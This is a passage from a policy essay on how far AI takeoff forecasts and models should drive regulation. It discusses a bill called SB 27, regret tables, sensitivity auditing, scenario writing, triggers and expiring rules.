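A rule can also pass because it does not depend on the model. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most new forecasts make no difference to someone with a strong proposal, such as an indefinite pause. A proposal that changes with every update is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place". This is a good reason not to base a campaign on a particular year. An indefinite pause does survive a doubling of any forecast date, but partly because its supporters have already decided that the risk is too high and too close. They still have to defend that judgement and justify the pause's downsides, and quoting a takeoff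 model would not help them.

### Borderline cases

Some decisions change only when a model's result crosses a threshold. The ministry in the earlier example could save £100 million by preparing for superhuman coders before the end of 2027. Halving the corrected model's 30 per cent chance to 15 per cent doesn't affect the decision to take a £10 million precaution, which breaks even at 10 per cent, but it reverses the decision to take a £20 million one, which breaks even at 20 per cent. The higher cost alone means that the ministry is using the same forecast as a prediction.

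SB 27's timetable is borderline in a similar way. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, May 2027, was five months away when Becker introduced the bill. If the true wait is twice as long, the milestone arrives in October 2027, and a law that took effect in January 2028 by the ordinary route would still be too late. If it is four times as long, the milestone arrives in August 2028, and the ordinary route would be fast enough. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the forecasts being roughly right.

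Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. This date can look like a forecast, but it is a target, so events cannot prove it wrong. If the year came from an estimate of how long the preparations would take, however, it would depend on that estimate. Fourteen years of preparation starting in 2026 would end in 2040, while seven would end in 2033 and 28 in 2054. The case for delay could hold under all three estimates, but only the 14-year estimate would support choosing 2040.

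Simulations that search for good policies are harder to classify. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite short stories about harm from AI as if certain policies were in force. A model matched to ratings by members of the public then scored how severe and widespread the harm seemed. A search program explored combinations of policies. For political manipulation alone, 31 possible measures gave more than 2 billion combinations.

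The best combination depended on how much weight the researchers gave to reducing harm, to cost and to public support. It contained only a few cheap and popular measures when they weighted the three equally, but many measures when they gave more weight to reducing harm. A government that enacted the best combination would therefore be relying on those weights and on scores that, as Barnett and colleagues point out, measure perceived rather than actual harm. They offer the combinations as a starting point for deliberation, and for that purpose the combinations only need to include some good ideas that officials would otherwise have missed.

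### A simulation that checks its own formula

Using the word "validate" can turn an exploration into a prediction. Hendrik Luuk's November 2026 preprint, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, is about how much faster a more intelligent AI could make discoveries. Its abstract states that simulations "validate this framework".

In the model, a simulated researcher repeatedly picks a hypothesis and tests it. Intelligence is a number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random, which succeeds with probability *r*, the share of productive hypotheses. The chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the researcher is.

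A researcher with β = 0.9 has an advantage of (0.9 + 0.1*r*) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*r*) over one with β = 0.1. If every hypothesis is productive (*r* = 1), intelligence makes no difference and the ratio is 1. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio approaches 9. Luuk concludes that the ratio of the two intelligence levels limits the speed-up, however difficult the task. Across six simulated scenarios, with 100 runs for each level of intelligence, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

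These results could hardly have contradicted the formula. The less intelligent researcher makes a good pick at least one time in ten on average, however poor the choices are, while the more intelligent one needs at least one test for each success. The simulation's rules therefore ensure that the first takes at most about ten times as long as the second to make the same number of discoveries.

The simulation does check one simplification. The formula assumes that the mix of hypotheses never changes, while the program removes each hypothesis after testing it. With about 5 per cent of hypotheses productive, the formula gives an advantage of 6.2, but the two simulated scenarios with roughly that share and no added obstacles gave 8.6 and 8.9. The simulation usefully shows that the limit of 9 still holds when the mix changes. But this is closer to verification than to validation, because the formula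 and the program share the same main assumption.

The model's limit on the more intelligent researcher's advantage depends on the assumption that test time is fixed, which Luuk calls the model's "strongest structural commitment". In one scenario, the less intelligent researcher needs 8,753 units of time and the more intelligent one 979. If the more intelligent researcher could design an instrument that halved the length of its tests from the start, it would need about 490 units, and its advantage would be about 18-fold, twice the supposed limit. Luuk argues that a new method would itself have to be tested at the old speed, but accepts that later tests could then be much faster and that the simulation does not capture this.

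Luuk also writes that the simulation illustrates what the framework implies and is not an empirical model of real AI systems, and asks other researchers to test the limit on real systems. That description is accurate, and the abstract should have used it. An official whose plans assumed that no AI could ever speed up discovery more than ninefold would be using the simulation as a prediction, and the only support for doing so would be the word "validate".

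### Choosing what works across many models

If no single model deserves trust, a government can look for a policy that does acceptably in many of them, an approach called *robust decision making*. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends something similar for risks to human survival, because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods reliably predict how AI will develop. According to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), planning on one scenario makes planners more likely to anchor on an early estimate and never revise it.

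One way to compare policies is by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. The losses in this table are invented.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, limits work | Fast progress, companies evade limits | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Verified reports and standby powers | 5 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
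| Strict cap now | 40 | 10 | 95 | 40 |

Doing nothing is best if progress is slow, and a strict cap is best if progress is fast and limits work. A government that wanted to avoid large regrets would choose the reports and standby powers, which are never much worse than the best option, and it could do so without having to judge which future is most likely.

The choice still depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose someone adds one in which progress is so fast that the standby powers come too late, with losses of 100, 95 and 30 from top to bottom. The largest regret is now 65 for the standby powers and 40 for the cap, so the choice changes to the cap. People who disagree about takeoff will disagree about which futures to include. The method usefully exposes that disagreement but cannot settle it.

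RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, sensibly separates investments that are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 from bets on short timelines. The first group includes technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The review puts aggressive near-term safety requirements in the second group and recommends that decision-makers openly acknowledge the bet. SB 27's reporting requirements belong mostly in the first group and its cap in the second.

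### Outside checks and triggers

The same review recommends that independent institutions routinely stress-test influential models. They would rebuild the models from scratch, build rival models with different structures, look for conditions under which the predictions fail, and compare the predictions with events. The review also recommends that forecasters be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

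Outsiders prompted corrections to AI 2027's timelines model, which shows what such checks can achieve. But checking code is much easier than checking an assumption about the future. A better-funded institution might not have settled the dispute between titotal and the AI Futures Project over how quickly doubling times would shrink.

Independence is also hard to achieve in a small field. The review acknowledges feedback from Kokotajlo and states that language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, while human researchers directed them and checked and revised the text. Both facts show how few people and tools are entirely independent of the industry, though neither makes the review's advice wrong.

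**Triggers can replace some predictions with measurements.** The review suggests that planners revisit their slower scenarios if, for example, AI systems prove able to complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. It warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. It notes that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

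The history also supports the opposite conclusion. Policymakers may have failed to respond because nobody had committed to responding. If takeoff lasts months, a trigger that only starts a discussion may achieve nothing. A legislature could compromise by setting a deadline for the review, with a modest default measure that takes effect if officials miss it.

Triggers also need accurate measurements. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. A trigger based on their own reports would have gone off even though they had slowed down. The AI tools are much better now, but triggers, like SB 27's limits, should rest on controlled trials instead of staff surveys. Companies own the most informative data, so triggers also depend on disclosure rules that someone can verify.

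### Auditing models and writing out scenarios

Saltelli and Funtowicz propose *sensitivity auditing*, a checklist for models that are about to inform policy. They want auditors to ask who owns a model and what the owner wants, to look for hidden assumptions, and to distrust excessive precision. They illustrate excessive precision with a museum guard who says a fossil is "60 million and 9 years old", having learnt nine years earlier that it was 60 million. Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days is slightly overprecise in the same way, although their text also says "about four months".

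The checklist also rejects the common practice of changing one input at a time. If ten uncertain inputs can each be low, central or high, this method tests only 21 of the 59,049 possible combinations. Errors in two inputs may be serious only when they occur together, which this method never tests.

An audit should also check whether the model can represent the right options. Flood modellers in Britain spent years comparing defences without considering whether water could be stored upstream. One reason was that their software filled in every hollow so that all water flowed downhill. Varying the old model's inputs would not have revealed the option, which emerged only when local people helped to build a new model.

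Saltelli and Funtowicz admit that opponents of a regulation can use audits to obstruct it, because American guidelines require agencies to let outsiders test how a model's conclusions change with its inputs. An opponent of SB 27 could always find some input that makes the delay negligible and demand another study. Saltelli and Funtowicz reply that openness from the start is a better defence than secrecy. A deadline for the audit and a rule that critics must defend the inputs they propose would also help.

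**Writing out a scenario for each proposal** takes less work, and can reveal faults that a numerical model would miss. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone proposing a policy to describe a plausible course of events in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story is following their incentives. When the project wrote a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause, it realised that most of the technology for verifying the agreement did not exist, so it added a crash programme to develop it.

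A single page about the bill, SB 27, might have done the same. A company that has to wait before using its newest AI model for research would look for a way around the delay and soon notice that models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations are exempt.

The project acknowledges that a scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, draws readers into arguments about unimportant details, and can make its writers more confident without making them less confused. It considers anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk. It also states that a policy that passes is not necessarily a good one. Another weakness is that the person who wants the policy usually writes the story in which it succeeds. A reader of the post added that the writer of a scenario decides, without saying so, who has the authority to act and who obeys. Asking an opponent to write a second scenario, in which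 the policy fails, would expose more of these choices.

### Rules that expire or adjust

A legislature can also limit the damage from a wrong number by making it temporary. If a cap lapses after two years unless legislators renew it, a mistaken figure holds back research for at most two years, and supporters have to produce evidence to keep it. But the cap may lapse at the worst moment, because legislators setting a deadline in 2027 would not know when takeoff will happen.

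SB 27 relies on adjustment instead. As Mowshowitz puts it, the government decides where the limits move over time. This keeps the rule in force, but companies cannot plan around a limit that may change every quarter, and each review is a chance to lobby. Adjustment also works only if officials learn something between reviews, and they cannot observe how much delay the rule has caused. If they estimate the delay each quarter with the same takeoff model, the rule will still depend on that model as much as before and change whenever the model is revised.

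### Whether doing nothing is also a bet

Supporters of early action have a good reply to all these cautions. A government that declines to regulate AI research is also relying on beliefs about the future, perhaps that progress will be slow, that companies will be careful enough, or that there will be time to respond later. Those beliefs haven't been validated either, and they usually haven't been written down, so outsiders can't find mistakes in them the way titotal did in AI 2027. RAND's review says that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question, and concludes that "waiting for consensus is not a strategy".

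Confidence in either slow or fast AI progress needs a defence. The review describes a forecasting experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records both underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. The second group was still doing so in the second year. The AI Futures Model had also made the recent acceleration at Anthropic look very unlikely. But the review also cites a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

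The reply therefore justifies holding both sides to the same standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would cost $20 billion and have a one in five chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster if one were coming. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 10 per cent. An opponent of the rule who accepts the other figures is claiming that the chance is lower, and it is fair to ask why. The opponent can't answer just by saying that the model is unvalidated, because their own figure is unvalidated too. The reply also supports acting on modest evidence where action is cheap or easy to undo.

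The fact that inaction is a gamble does not show that the two sides' beliefs are equally well supported, and it does not help a legislator decide where to set a cap. To favour or oppose a rule, someone only needs to believe that its benefits are greater or smaller than its costs. To prefer a cap of 15 per cent to one of 10 or 30, a legislator also has to know how the benefits and costs change as the cap moves.

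The reply can also be used to defend too many policies. A government that wanted to subsidise a race against China could say, just as truly, that holding back rests on an untested model. RAND's review similarly says that the argument that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared can, taken to extremes, justify "almost any level of precautionary spending". Regulation has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, such as research that nobody does and small companies that never start. There is a strong reason to give more weight to the danger of losing control over AI, because it may be irreversible, while legislators can repeal a bad cap. But how much weight that danger deserves still depends on how likely it is and on whether the cap would reduce it.

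Governments can make their assumptions about inaction explicit. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures built from six uncertainties. Because officials are meant to test policies against them, the scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government, so they describe what might happen if Britain did nothing new. Ministers could test that choice like any other, by doubling the speed of progress in each scenario and asking whether they would still choose to do nothing.
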